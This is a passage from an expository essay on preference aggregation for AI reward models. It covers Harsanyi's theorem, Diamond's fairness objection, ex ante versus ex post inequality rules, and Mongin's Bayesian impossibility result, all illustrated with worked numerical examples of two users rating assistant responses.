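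That condition is demanding. Ana might have to choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either a response that scores 9 on both honesty and kindness or one that scores 1 on both. The second gives either a response that is honest but unkind (9 and 1) or one that is kind but dishonest (1 and 9). Each value has an even chance of a 9 or a 1 in both tosses, so the condition requires Ana to be indifferent between them. But if she thinks kindness is worth little without honesty, she will prefer the first toss because it offers a chance of getting both. Her utility is then not a weighted sum of scores. The group can still add her utility to Ben's, but it can't summarize what she cares about with one weight per value.

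The two orders can also give different results when people score the responses differently. Suppose Ana now puts 80 percent of the weight on kindness and Ben puts 80 percent on honesty, the reverse of before. Response X gets 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 from Ana and the same from Ben, so both prefer Y, which gets 4. But the average value weights are still equal, and X's average score is 5 on each value. If the value-first order uses these averages, X gets a 5 and ranks above Y, even though both people prefer Y.

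The error comes from averaging the weights and the scores separately. For each value, the person-first order multiplies each person's weight by that person's own score before averaging across people. The difference between the two calculations is the covariance of weights and scores, which measures whether people who care more about a value also give higher scores on it. Here the covariance is −1.2 for both honesty and kindness, which accounts for the whole gap between 2.6 and 5. With the original weights it is +1.2 for each value, which explains the earlier 7.4. A developer could therefore use separate averages if weights and scores were uncorrelated, but they may well be correlated, since people who care a lot about honesty may be stricter judges of it.

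### How much each person counts

Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the person weights. Like value weights, they have no meaning until somebody chooses the units. Doubling Ana's utility for every response doesn't change her preferences over lotteries. But if the person weights stay equal, it turns the gentle response's win into an 18-point tie and raises the group's weight on honesty from 50 to 60 percent.

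This choice is implicit in the table above, where Ana's value weights add up to 1 and so do Ben's. A response that scores 10 on both values therefore gives each person a utility of 10, and one that scores 0 on both gives each a utility of 0. Equal person weights then imply that getting a perfect response instead of a useless one matters as much to Ana as to Ben. This is hard to believe if Ana is about to invest her savings in the plan and Ben is only curious.

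One remedy is to use the same range for everyone. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) start from Harsanyi's theorem and add conditions that determine the weights. One condition, anonymity, requires that the group's ranking stay the same if people exchange preferences. Peitler and Schlag derive two rules, which both score each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, then add the scores across people. The first rule uses only the options on the menu, while the second uses every option that could arise.

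When only the blunt and gentle responses are compared, Ana gives the blunt one a 1 and the gentle one a 0, and Ben does the opposite, so the first rule produces a tie. Adding Y to the comparison lowers the bottom of Ana's scale. She now gives the gentle response a third of a point, and it beats the blunt one by 1.33 to 1, although nobody chooses Y. Under the second rule, if the possible responses include perfect and useless ones, the gentle response wins by 1.3 to 1.1 regardless of which responses are compared. An assistant can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, so under the first rule a developer could influence the result by choosing which of them to compare.

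The economist Amartya Sen raised a related complaint that Harsanyi's theorem takes one fixed set of utility functions, so the weights could be different if people's utilities changed. Mongin addresses this by considering a rule that ranks lotteries for every possible set of utility functions, and requiring it to compare two lotteries using only people's utilities for those two. If there are at least three outcomes, the rule must then use the same person weights for every set of utility functions. One can also require the rule to treat people equally, which would make the weights equal, but the utilities still need comparable units.

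According to an online comment by Nebel, the philosopher John Broome thinks the theorem's conclusion itself provides a basis for comparing benefits to different people. On this view, when we judge whether a benefit to Ana counts for more than a benefit to Ben, we are also judging which benefit is larger. A developer who accepted this would first have to judge some trade-offs between users directly, and could then infer the units from those judgments, which would make the weights meaningful.

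### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi saw the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes how people choose between lotteries, and that nobody had shown it to measure how well off they are. The economist John Weymark added that Ana's ranking could also be represented by the square roots of her utilities, which put the options in the same order. The group's formula would then have to square Ana's numbers before adding them to the others. On this view, the sum in Harsanyi's theorem reflects a choice of notation and has no moral significance.

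Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by adding a utilitarian observer to the model, who has an independent measure of each person's welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. The measure puts outcomes in the same order as the person's own utility, but it might rise at a different rate. They then assume that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the expected utility axioms and the indifference version of the Pareto principle.

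This rules out, for example, an observer who ranks responses by total welfare and takes welfare to be the square root of utility. W, W′ and Y tie, with totals of 3 + 1, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2. By independence, a coin toss between W and W′ also ties with Y. But the toss gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 5 each, so they are indifferent between it and a response that gives each of them 5 for certain, and the observer must be too. That response has a total welfare of about 4.5, so it beats Y. The observer would therefore have to rank the toss both equal to Y and above it, which is impossible.

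Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's welfare levels can vary independently and continuously, any such curve leads to a contradiction, so welfare must equal utility apart from the choice of zero and unit. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's welfare. The weights may still be unequal, which they acknowledge is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view. They present the result as an answer to Sen but leave open whether the premises are true.

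In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that words like "well-being" did not refer to a precise numerical scale before decision theory. Harsanyi therefore had no earlier quantity to confuse with utility, and he could reasonably propose a scale and then ask whether utilitarianism holds on it. If Greaves is right, the dispute is largely about what words like "well-being" mean.

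A version of Sen's objection still applies to ratings from a form. Suppose Ana is indifferent between a response she rates 4 overall and a coin toss between responses she rates 9 and 1. Her rating can't be her utility, because the average rating of the toss is 5. The square root of her rating would fit, since 2 is halfway between 3 and 1. If the same is true of Ben, Harsanyi's theorem supports adding the square roots of their ratings, and adding the ratings themselves would give too much weight to high scores. A developer can learn how people's ratings relate to their utilities only by asking them about gambles, and ordinary rating forms don't include such questions.

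### Linear targets from comparisons alone

Another argument for a weighted sum starts from the comparisons that AI developers collect. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide users into types and give each type its own reward function. In their model, the probability that someone picks one response over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. They ask which ways of combining the types' rewards give the same ranking of responses for every set of rewards that fits the data. They prove that, under weak conditions, the combination must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

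The reason is that comparisons do not reveal where anyone's zero lies. Suppose W gives Ana a reward of 9 and Ben a reward of 1, while Y gives each of them 4. Maximizing the minimum reward selects Y. Adding 10 to all of Ben's rewards leaves his choices unchanged, but the minimum is now 9 for W and still 4 for Y, so the same rule selects W. Maximizing the product of the two rewards, a rule named after the economist John Nash, also switches from Y to W. Maximizing the sum selects W both times, by 10 to 8 and then by 20 to 18.

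This argument doesn't require the group to satisfy the expected utility axioms, but it does depend on the assumed link between rewards and choices, which also sets the units for comparing people's rewards. Under the usual formula, if Ana's reward for the blunt response is 2 points higher than for the gentle one, she picks the blunt response 88 percent of the time. If Ben's gap is 4 points the other way, he picks the gentle response 98 percent of the time, and the average reward favors the gentle response. But if Ben answers carelessly and picks the gentle response only 73 percent of the time, his estimated gap shrinks to 1 point and the average favors the blunt response. People who answer more consistently therefore have more influence, whether or not they care more.

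Among the affine rules, Shirali and colleagues favor the plain average across users, because counting people unequally would need a strong reason. They also prove that a developer can't learn this average from anonymous comparisons. Standard training instead ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives in the data, a rule economists call the Borda count. In one example, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward at 1.33, while medium ones get 1. Direct preference optimization, a common method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, still ranks medium summaries first, even with unlimited data.

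The Borda count is not subject to the theorem because it scores each response partly by the rewards of its competitors. This scoring also makes it fragile. In another example, raising the share of a third response in the data from 2 to 4 percent changes which of the other two wins. Even a little information about who made which comparison helps, such as knowing that two comparisons came from the same user. However, Shirali and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to find the average reward and use the data efficiently has to train individualized reward models, which take considerable resources to train and store. This amounts to the person-first order, with a separate model for each kind of person.

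### Does an AI have to satisfy the axioms?

Some writers on AI alignment have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue directly for a utilitarian AI. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to a hypothetical "friendly AI" and concludes that the AI's utility function should probably not include a term for equality. The post describes the theorem's premises as more trustworthy than intuitions about how to distribute utility.

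Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out this argument and reject its use. They deny that a rational person or AI must satisfy the expected utility axioms. If Ana faces a hard choice between honesty and kindness, she may consider neither option better without considering them equally good. Her preferences are then incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them and be added to other people's. An AI's preferences could also be coherent only within a particular task. Even someone who accepts the axioms for individuals can reject them for a group, as Diamond did because of fairness.

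Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether developers collect the right preferences. Harsanyi's theorem most naturally applies to people's preferences about their own welfare, but a company may ask people which response is less harmful or follows instructions better. In the judgment table, these answers are scores in a single column. If most raters overlook a certain kind of discrimination, averaging their answers will not reveal how much harm it does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, or in some cases giving a veto to those with a special claim, such as copyright holders.

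Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' more ambitious proposal is to align AI systems with standards that the affected people negotiate, which need not rank every possible outcome. They argue partly that having a single powerful AI optimize the preferences of all humanity is computationally intractable and politically infeasible. These objections are weaker against a reward model for one assistant. They accept that a single reward can be reasonable in narrow contexts, such as help with math homework, where people are willing to trade one value against another. For an assistant that works across many contexts, they suggest that developers could, as an intermediate step, train a separate reward model for each value and vary the weights with the context.

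A developer who rejects the axioms on principle may still end up with them in practice, because standard reinforcement learning maximizes an expected total of rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a single reward ranks all possible ways of behaving exactly as some combination of several rewards' expected totals does, then a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Their result covers Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current situation and the action taken in it. Except in special cases, a single reward of this kind therefore can't express a rule that protects whichever total is lowest, or one that gives honesty absolute priority over kindness.

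The result still allows a developer to set the reward for each response to the lower of Ana's and Ben's utilities and then maximize the expected reward. But this can't protect the person with the lower expected utility overall. It is the first of the two versions of the minimum above. It satisfies the expected utility axioms but can choose Y even when both Ana and Ben prefer the coin toss between W and W′.

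Even a weighted sum runs into trouble if people differ in how much they care about the future. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 points a day and work earns 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only 10 percent. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
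| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent prefers to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same rewards, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem combines Harsanyi's premises with dynamic consistency, which requires that what the agent prefers today to do tomorrow is what it will still prefer tomorrow. If the separate objectives can discount the future at different rates and all of them count, no combined ranking can meet these conditions with Markovian rewards. The rewards must depend on past events, and Pitis shows that tracking one extra number for each objective is enough.

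In the example, the agent can stick to its plan if it remembers how much each objective has been discounted since the first day. On the second day, it multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. Starting work is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work.

The same correction would shift the balance between Ana and Ben if an assistant served both for a long time. Suppose they begin with equal person weights, but each step of delay reduces value by 10 percent for Ana and by half for Ben. After ten steps, Ben's weight is less than 0.3 percent of Ana's. With shared scores and the original 80–20 value weights, the group's weight on honesty rises from 50 to almost 80 percent, although neither has changed their mind about honesty. Pitis also proposes historical discounting, which gives up some consistency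 over time for fairness between generations.

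## Diamond's objection and fairness between people

A group that follows Harsanyi's theorem adds up people's utilities, so two options with the same total are equally good however the total is divided. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued that this ignores fair chances, with the example of a prize that only one person can have. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal claims to it, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. The group can give it to Ana or toss a coin for it.

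| Sure prize | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 |

| Coin toss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 |

With equal person weights, the total is 1 in every column, so Harsanyi's sum makes the two options equally good. The independence axiom leads to the same result. The group is indifferent between Ana getting the prize and Ben getting it, so swapping one for the other on one side of a coin makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Giving Ana the prize on both heads and tails is the same as giving it to her for sure, and swapping in Ben on tails turns this into the toss. Diamond thinks the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance.

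The Pareto principle can't settle this, because Ana prefers the sure prize and Ben prefers the toss. Diamond accepts independence for Ana's and Ben's own preferences. As Epstein and Segal (1992) explain in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, he disputes it for the group's ranking.

Epstein and Segal recall the case of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge at his trial said the crew should have drawn lots, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. Harsanyi could accept the second reason, since less corruption is a better result, but Diamond's objection rests on the first.

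Training on rewards does not make an assistant's lottery over responses fair. Suppose a model starts with odds of 95 to 5 for a response that favors Ana over one that favors Ben. If the two responses have equal rewards, training in the ideal case leaves those odds unchanged. The developer could even the odds by giving Ben's response a higher reward, but the right amount would depend on the starting odds. A fixed reward for each response can't express Diamond's preference, which is about the probabilities of the responses.

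### Judging chances or judging results

The group prefers the toss only if it cares about inequality and combines each row first. Suppose it accounts for inequality by taking square roots before adding across people. In the ex ante approach, the toss gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each, so it scores √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. The sure prize scores √1 + √0 = 1. In the ex post approach, the group takes square roots within heads and within tails. One person has 1 and the other has 0 in every column of both tables, so both options score 1.

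The ex post result matches one of Harsanyi's replies to Diamond. According to Segal's summary in *Randomization and fairness*, Harsanyi argued that a lottery does not create an equal allocation, because one person still ends up with the prize and the other with nothing.

Without the square roots, the order would make no difference. Mongin and Pivato (2016) point out in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* that Harsanyi's weighted sum satisfies both the ex ante and the ex post criteria, which is possible because everyone shares the same probabilities. Fleurbaey (2009) writes in *Assessing risky social situations* that any group that wants to count inequality must choose between the Pareto principle and expected utility for the group, just as a group that uses the minimum must.

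The economist Roger Myerson called this the timing effect and linked it to the dispute over whether to judge a society by its actual incomes or by its economic opportunities. *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) gives an example about trade. Half the workers are in domestic services and half in manufacturing, and all earn $1,000 a month without trade. With trade, manufacturing wages become $1,500 if foreign demand is strong and $600 if it is weak. If both are equally likely, the expected wage in manufacturing is $1,050, so trade looks good ex ante if workers don't mind the risk too much. Ex post, a government that cares most about the lowest wages will reject trade, because weak demand leaves half the workers with $600 and strong demand doesn't raise wages in domestic services.

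The ex ante approach also overlooks inequality in the results. Suppose a third option gives both people a prize on heads and neither a prize on tails. Ana and Ben each have an expected utility of 0.5, so the ex ante score is 1.41, the same as for the toss. But under this option, neither person ever ends up with less than the other. In *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) argue from examples like these that a good rule has to consider both chances and results.

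Judging results first doesn't by itself solve the problem. If we add the square roots of each person's result, both-or-neither scores 2 on heads and 0 on tails, an average of 1, the same as the toss. The square root affects how the rule weighs the coin's outcomes as well as how it weighs people, so the rule penalizes risk as well as inequality. Suppose the alternative is a certain 0.4 for each person. Ana and Ben both prefer both-or-neither, which gives each of them 0.5 on average, but the rule still ranks the certain 0.4 higher, by 1.26 to 1. Fleurbaey considers this hard to justify, since neither option involves any inequality.

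### Tossing the coin again

If tossing a coin is fairer than giving Ana the prize, it should still be fairer after the coin has landed heads and she is about to collect the prize. The group would then toss again, and if it kept reasoning this way, nobody would ever get the prize. This is dynamic inconsistency, the same fault that made Pitis's agent put off work every day.

Epstein and Segal reply that the first toss changes what people can claim, because Ana and Ben had equal chances and Ana won. They judge each remaining choice as part of the whole lottery, including the side of the coin that didn't come up. Giving Ana the prize after heads keeps each person's overall chance at one half. A plan to toss again after heads would have given Ana a chance of one quarter and Ben three quarters. If the group adds the square roots of these chances, the sum is 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, which is less than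 the 1.41 from equal chances, so the group gives Ana the prize.

Epstein and Segal's own rule does not use square roots. They keep the strong Pareto principle and replace independence for the group with two other conditions. If two options are equally good, a lottery that gives the first a probability of one third must be as good as one that gives it two thirds. And if two options are equally good for the group but people disagree about which is better, an even lottery between them must be better than either. With continuity, these conditions require the group to rank lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. If Ana's is *a* and Ben's is *b*, one such function is

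λ(*a*² + *b*²) + 2*ab*,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The sure prize gets λ and the toss gets (1 + λ)/2, which is always higher. As λ approaches 1, the function approaches (*a* + *b*)², which ranks options as Harsanyi's sum does.

Another of their examples shows how the weights change after a toss. Ana and Ben have one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. The first unit of money a person gets is worth 2, and the second adds 1. The group multiplies their expected utilities, so the best plan is to toss for the health and give each person one unit of money, which yields 7 × 7 = 49. If Ana wins and the group applies the formula afresh, it will give her money to Ben, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. Epstein and Segal's method changes the formula to *ab* + 12*a* + 2*b*, where *a* is Ana's utility and *b* is Ben's. The original plan then gets 172 and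 the new one 156, so Ana keeps her money. The 12 that multiplies her utility is the utility Ben would have had if he had won.

So the ex ante approach can satisfy the Pareto principle and be dynamically consistent, but an assistant that followed it would have to keep track of who had lost earlier lotteries and what chances they had been given.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, rejected the idea that groups should be exempt from the rules of rational choice that bind individuals. He also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people would want to reassign genes at random for the sake of fairness. Epstein and Segal agree, but argue that their rule explains this better. Under their rule, birth was already a lottery, so a second one adds nothing and can make matters worse. The utilitarian sum is the same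 with or without the reassignment. If transplants were free and safe, it would also be unchanged by a lottery that forced a healthy person to swap organs with someone whose organ had failed.

However, Epstein and Segal do not specify when the first toss took place or what the initial weights are. Suppose the army must draft one of two people who differ only in eye color, and it always drafts the one with green eyes. Each had an even chance of escaping the draft when judged from before birth, but the green-eyed person has no chance when judged from today. Two developers could therefore accept the same rule and disagree about whether an assistant that always favors Ana is unfair.

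Fleurbaey has a more serious objection, which memory does not solve. Like the minimum of expected utilities in the earlier toss between W and W′, the ex ante rule can rank a lottery above an alternative while ranking every possible result of the lottery below it. The rule ranks the toss above a certain 0.4 each, by 1.41 to 1.26, but ranks either result of the toss below 0.4 each, by 1 to 1.26. Fleurbaey gives a larger example in which climate change harms either the low latitudes or the high ones. Both results are much worse than no climate change, but climate change is harmless under an ex ante rule if nobody's expected welfare falls.

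Fleurbaey considers an adviser who shares the group's values and already knows how the coin will land. The adviser would recommend 0.4 each however it lands, so the group can follow the advice without hearing it. The argument is persuasive if only results matter. Someone who thinks chances matter too can answer that the adviser ranks the results without considering how they came about, and that Ana and Ben both wanted the toss.

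### Counting unfairness as part of the result

The philosopher John Broome defends a way to accept Diamond's judgment without giving up independence. Losing a fair toss is a different outcome from losing without having had a chance, so the zeros in Ben's two rows need not have the same value. If losing without a chance is 0.2 worse for Ben, the sure prize totals 0.8 and the toss still totals 1. The independence argument fails because giving the prize to Ben instead of Ana on one side of the coin also changes the outcome of losing on the other. After heads there is no reason to toss again, since Ben has had his chance.

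Fleurbaey treats having had a chance to win as a fact about a person's own situation, which can count toward utility like any other such fact. But it is hard to decide how much this chance should count. If the 0.2 measures how much Ben minds, he has no claim to a fair chance if he is easygoing. If the developer sets it regardless of what Ben thinks, the sum may be lower for an option that Ana and Ben both prefer. A developer who can add such penalties freely can also make almost any set of choices fit the independence axiom, so the axiom rules out little.

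### Rules that attend to chances and results

Fleurbaey's own rule assumes that the scores already include everything relevant about fairness. For each outcome, it finds the score that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. It then averages these scores, weighted by probability. With square roots, a result of 1 and 0 is as good as 0.25 each, because (√1 + √0)/2 = 0.5 and 0.5² = 0.25. The toss is therefore worth 0.25. Both-or-neither is worth 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so its average is 0.5.

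Fleurbaey derives this form from three requirements. An option must be at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every outcome. The group must follow unanimous preferences when there is no risk, and also when everyone is certain to end up equal. The last requirement rules out the plain ex post sum of square roots.

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler instead suggest averaging an ex ante rule and an ex post rule, both based on the Gini index of inequality. For two people, a common welfare measure based on this index gives the lower score three quarters of the weight and the higher score one quarter. On the options here, this measure gives the same numbers as Fleurbaey's calculation when applied ex post, and the same numbers as square roots when applied ex ante. Each number in the table is the certain score for both people that would be as good as the option under that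 rule.

| Rule | Sure prize | Coin toss | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ex ante, square roots | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ex post, plain sum of square roots | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ex post, Fleurbaey's rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half ex ante, half ex post | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Only the last rule puts the toss above the sure prize and both-or-neither above the toss. Gajdos and Maurin prove that this kind of compromise is hard to avoid under their axioms. The main axiom says that if the group considers each person's prospects and each outcome's distribution at least as good under one option as under another, it must consider the first option at least as good overall, and strictly better if any of these comparisons is strict. Together with continuity, monotonicity and two conditions on how scores scale, this axiom forces every option's value to lie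 strictly between its ex ante and ex post values whenever the two differ. Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, later developed a measure with a term for the correlation between people's results. Their measure can also favor both a shared fate and a lottery over an unfair allocation.

Fleurbaey objects that mixed rules combine the faults of both approaches, and some alternatives to the toss show this. The mixed rule values the toss at 0.375, so it rejects the toss if the alternative is 0.4 each, although both people prefer the toss. If the alternative is 0.3 each, it chooses the toss, although either result is worth only 0.25. It also recommends tossing again after heads, unless the group adds a memory like Epstein and Segal's.

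Fleurbaey's rule never recommends another toss, since it values the toss and the sure prize equally. But it also ranks the toss below 0.4 each, so it breaks the Pareto principle when a gamble leads to inequality. In practice, the group also can't evaluate a risk to one person separately from everyone else's welfare. Suppose Ana can have 0.4 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0, and nothing she does affects Ben. If Ben has 0, the rule favors the gamble, which scores 0.125 against 0.1 for the certain option. If Ben has 1, it favors the certain option, which scores 0.67 against 0.63 for the gamble. Fleurbaey notes that this could force people to take account of past generations, whose welfare no decision can change. A developer applying the rule to millions of users would need to know how the unaffected ones were doing before testing a risky change on a few.

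### When the same person loses on every value

Replacing heads and tails with honesty and kindness turns the two options in Diamond's example into judgment tables for two responses.

| Table P | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 |

| Table Q | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 |

In P, each person finds the response good on one value and bad on the other. In Q, Ana finds it good on both and Ben finds it bad on both. Every column contains one 1 and one 0, so a value-first rule that ignores names within a column gives honesty the same group score in P as in Q, and likewise for kindness. The two tables must therefore tie. Greater aversion to inequality doesn't break the tie, because it lowers the group scores by the same amount in both tables.

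An inequality-averse person-first rule can rank P above Q. Averaging the two values for each person gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each in P, while in Q Ana gets 1 and Ben gets 0. Adding the square roots of these averages gives about 1.41 for P and 1 for Q.

Welfare economists know this problem well. Seth (2009), in *A Class of Association Sensitive Multidimensional Welfare Indices*, calls the change from P to Q an association increasing transfer, because one person ends up with the higher score on every dimension. Most welfare indices don't reflect this change, because some, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, leave out inequality between people, and others measure only how far apart people are on each dimension separately.

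Seth proposes a person-first index that uses a power mean for each step. A power mean is a quasi-arithmetic mean whose transformation is a power, and a lower power gives more weight to low scores. Seth proves that a change like the one from P to Q lowers the index exactly when the power for combining people is lower than the power for combining values. If the powers are equal, the change makes no difference, which fits the earlier result that the two orders agree when both steps use the same transformation.

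If the power for people is higher, the index rises, so working person by person does not guarantee a preference for tables like P. Responses X and W from before follow the same pattern, with 9s and 1s in place of 1s and 0s. If Ana and Ben each combine their own scores with the geometric mean, X gives them 3 each and W gives them 9 and 1. A plain average across people then favors W, by 5 to 3. That preference could be reasonable if honesty without kindness is of little use to anyone, since W gives one person a response that works.

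The value-first order can also make a distinction that the person-first order doesn't. In a third table, R, Ana and Ben both give the response 1 for honesty and 0 for kindness. The person-first rule with square roots scores R and P the same, because everyone's average is 0.5 in both. A value-first rule that applies Fleurbaey's calculation to each column gives R 0.5 and P 0.25, the same scores the calculation gave both-or-neither and the toss. But the reason for favoring both-or-neither was that the toss always leaves somebody with nothing. That reason doesn't apply to P, where Ana and Ben each get their 1 and their 0 together, so neither ends up behind overall. Favoring R over P requires the further claim that inequality in honesty is bad even when kindness makes up for it.

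For an AI developer, the tie between P and Q means that an assistant can score well on every value while completely failing one group of users. Suppose a developer tests two assistants with 100 users on five values, and 80 users are satisfied on each value in both tests. With the first assistant, every user is dissatisfied on exactly one value. With the second, the same 20 users are dissatisfied on all five, perhaps because they write in a dialect that it handles badly. The average and spread of scores on each value would be the same for both assistants. Combining each person's scores first gives everyone 0.8 with the first assistant, but gives 80 people 1 and 20 people 0 with the second. If we then average the square roots of people's scores, the second assistant is only as good as one that gives everybody 0.64.

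To notice the difference, the developer has to know which scores came from the same person. If a separate panel scores each value, the developer can't know this, however large the panels are. Giving extra weight to a group, such as speakers of one dialect, would help only if the developer had already identified that group. The developer could instead give Ben more weight on kindness whenever he scores a response badly on honesty, but then the group's kindness score would depend on the honesty scores, and the rule would no longer be value-first.

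## Mongin's impossibility and agreement for conflicting reasons

Diamond and Harsanyi disagreed about fairness, but in their examples everyone agrees on the probabilities. Ana and Ben both expect the coin to land heads half the time. In most real decisions, people also disagree about what will happen. If they differ in both beliefs and wishes, the two disagreements can cancel out, so that everyone favors the same option for opposite reasons.

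### A duel that both sides want

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either could back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to having no duel and −5 to losing, which means death. Each is at least 85 percent sure he will win. At 85 percent, fighting has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1, so both prefer the duel.

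They can't both be right, because the chances they give themselves of winning add up to 170 percent. If the group adds the two men's utilities, the duel comes to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, and having no duel comes to 0. The group therefore prefers no duel, whatever it believes about who will win. But the Pareto principle requires it to prefer the duel. Gilboa and colleagues reject the principle in this case. They claim only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

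The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had described a similar problem in 1968. A panel of experts judges how desirable and how likely various outcomes are. Every expert may prefer one option even though the average utilities and average probabilities favor another. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

### What the theorems rule out

The two men's probabilities are subjective, meaning they describe what each man believes. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, a rational person has subjective probabilities for the possible states of the world and a utility for each outcome, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Economists often call such a person Bayesian.

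A group could try to be Bayesian by settling its probabilities and its utilities separately. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider procedures that meet these conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on people's probabilities.
- The group's utilities depend only on people's utilities.
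- If people's beliefs are unanimous, the group adopts them.
- The group never makes a choice that violates the Pareto principle.

They prove that the procedure for beliefs must then be dictatorial, so the group always takes its probabilities from the same person.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) proves a nearly as negative result without requiring the group to combine beliefs and utilities separately. It assumes only that the group satisfies Savage's axioms, as its members do, and follows the Pareto principle.

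Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, states the exact conditions for two people in a simpler version of Savage's theory. Suppose that Ana and Ben assign different probabilities to the states. Their utility functions are not equivalent, and they are not exact opposites either. Each person's utility for an outcome is the same in every state. What is possible then depends on the version of the Pareto principle:

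- Under the weak version, the group must prefer an option if everyone strictly prefers it. This is possible only if the group copies both the probabilities and the utilities of one person.
- Under the strong version, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, no group ranking is possible. Even copying Ana fails, because Ben may have a preference where Ana is indifferent.

The proof takes only a few lines. Pick an outcome to which everyone assigns a utility of 0, and consider an option that gives another outcome *r* in state *s* and the zero outcome in every other state. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's, so

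*p*(*s*)*u*(*r*) = *L*_A *p*_A(*s*)*u*_A(*r*) + *L*_B *p*_B(*s*)*u*_B(*r*).

Here *p* and *u* without a subscript belong to the group, and *L*_A and *L*_B are the person weights. If *r* is certain, the probabilities drop out, and *u*(*r*) = *L*_A *u*_A(*r*) + *L*_B *u*_B(*r*). Substituting this into the first equation gives

*L*_A (*p*(*s*) − *p*_A(*s*)) *u*_A(*r*) + *L*_B (*p*(*s*) − *p*_B(*s*)) *u*_B(*r*) = 0.

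The equation has to hold for every outcome *r*. Since neither utility function is a multiple of the other, both terms must always be zero. If Ana and Ben both count, the group's probabilities must therefore equal both Ana's and Ben's, which is impossible because the two differ.

For larger groups, the theorem applies only if people are more diverse. People's probabilities are linearly independent if nobody's can be written as a weighted combination of everyone else's. If they are, a group that satisfies even the weak Pareto principle must adopt one person's utilities. If people's utilities are independent in a similar sense, the group must adopt one person's probabilities. No group can satisfy the strong Pareto principle if the probabilities are independent and at least two people's utilities are neither equivalent nor opposite, or if the utilities are independent and at least two people's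 probabilities differ. If neither the probabilities nor the utilities are independent, the group may have other options. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same utilities but different probabilities, while a third person has different utilities and probabilities exactly halfway between theirs. The group can then use the halfway probabilities and add up all three people's utilities. Its expected utility is the sum of theirs, so it satisfies even the strong Pareto principle.

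### Two people who prefer X for opposite reasons

The same thing can happen with values when nothing is uncertain. Suppose Ana again puts 80 percent of the weight on honesty and Ben 80 percent on kindness. Their scores for response X are a little less extreme than before, and both give response Y a 6 on each value.

| Response X | Weights (honesty, kindness) | Honesty | Kindness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
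| Ana | 0.8, 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Ben | 0.2, 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Averages | 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

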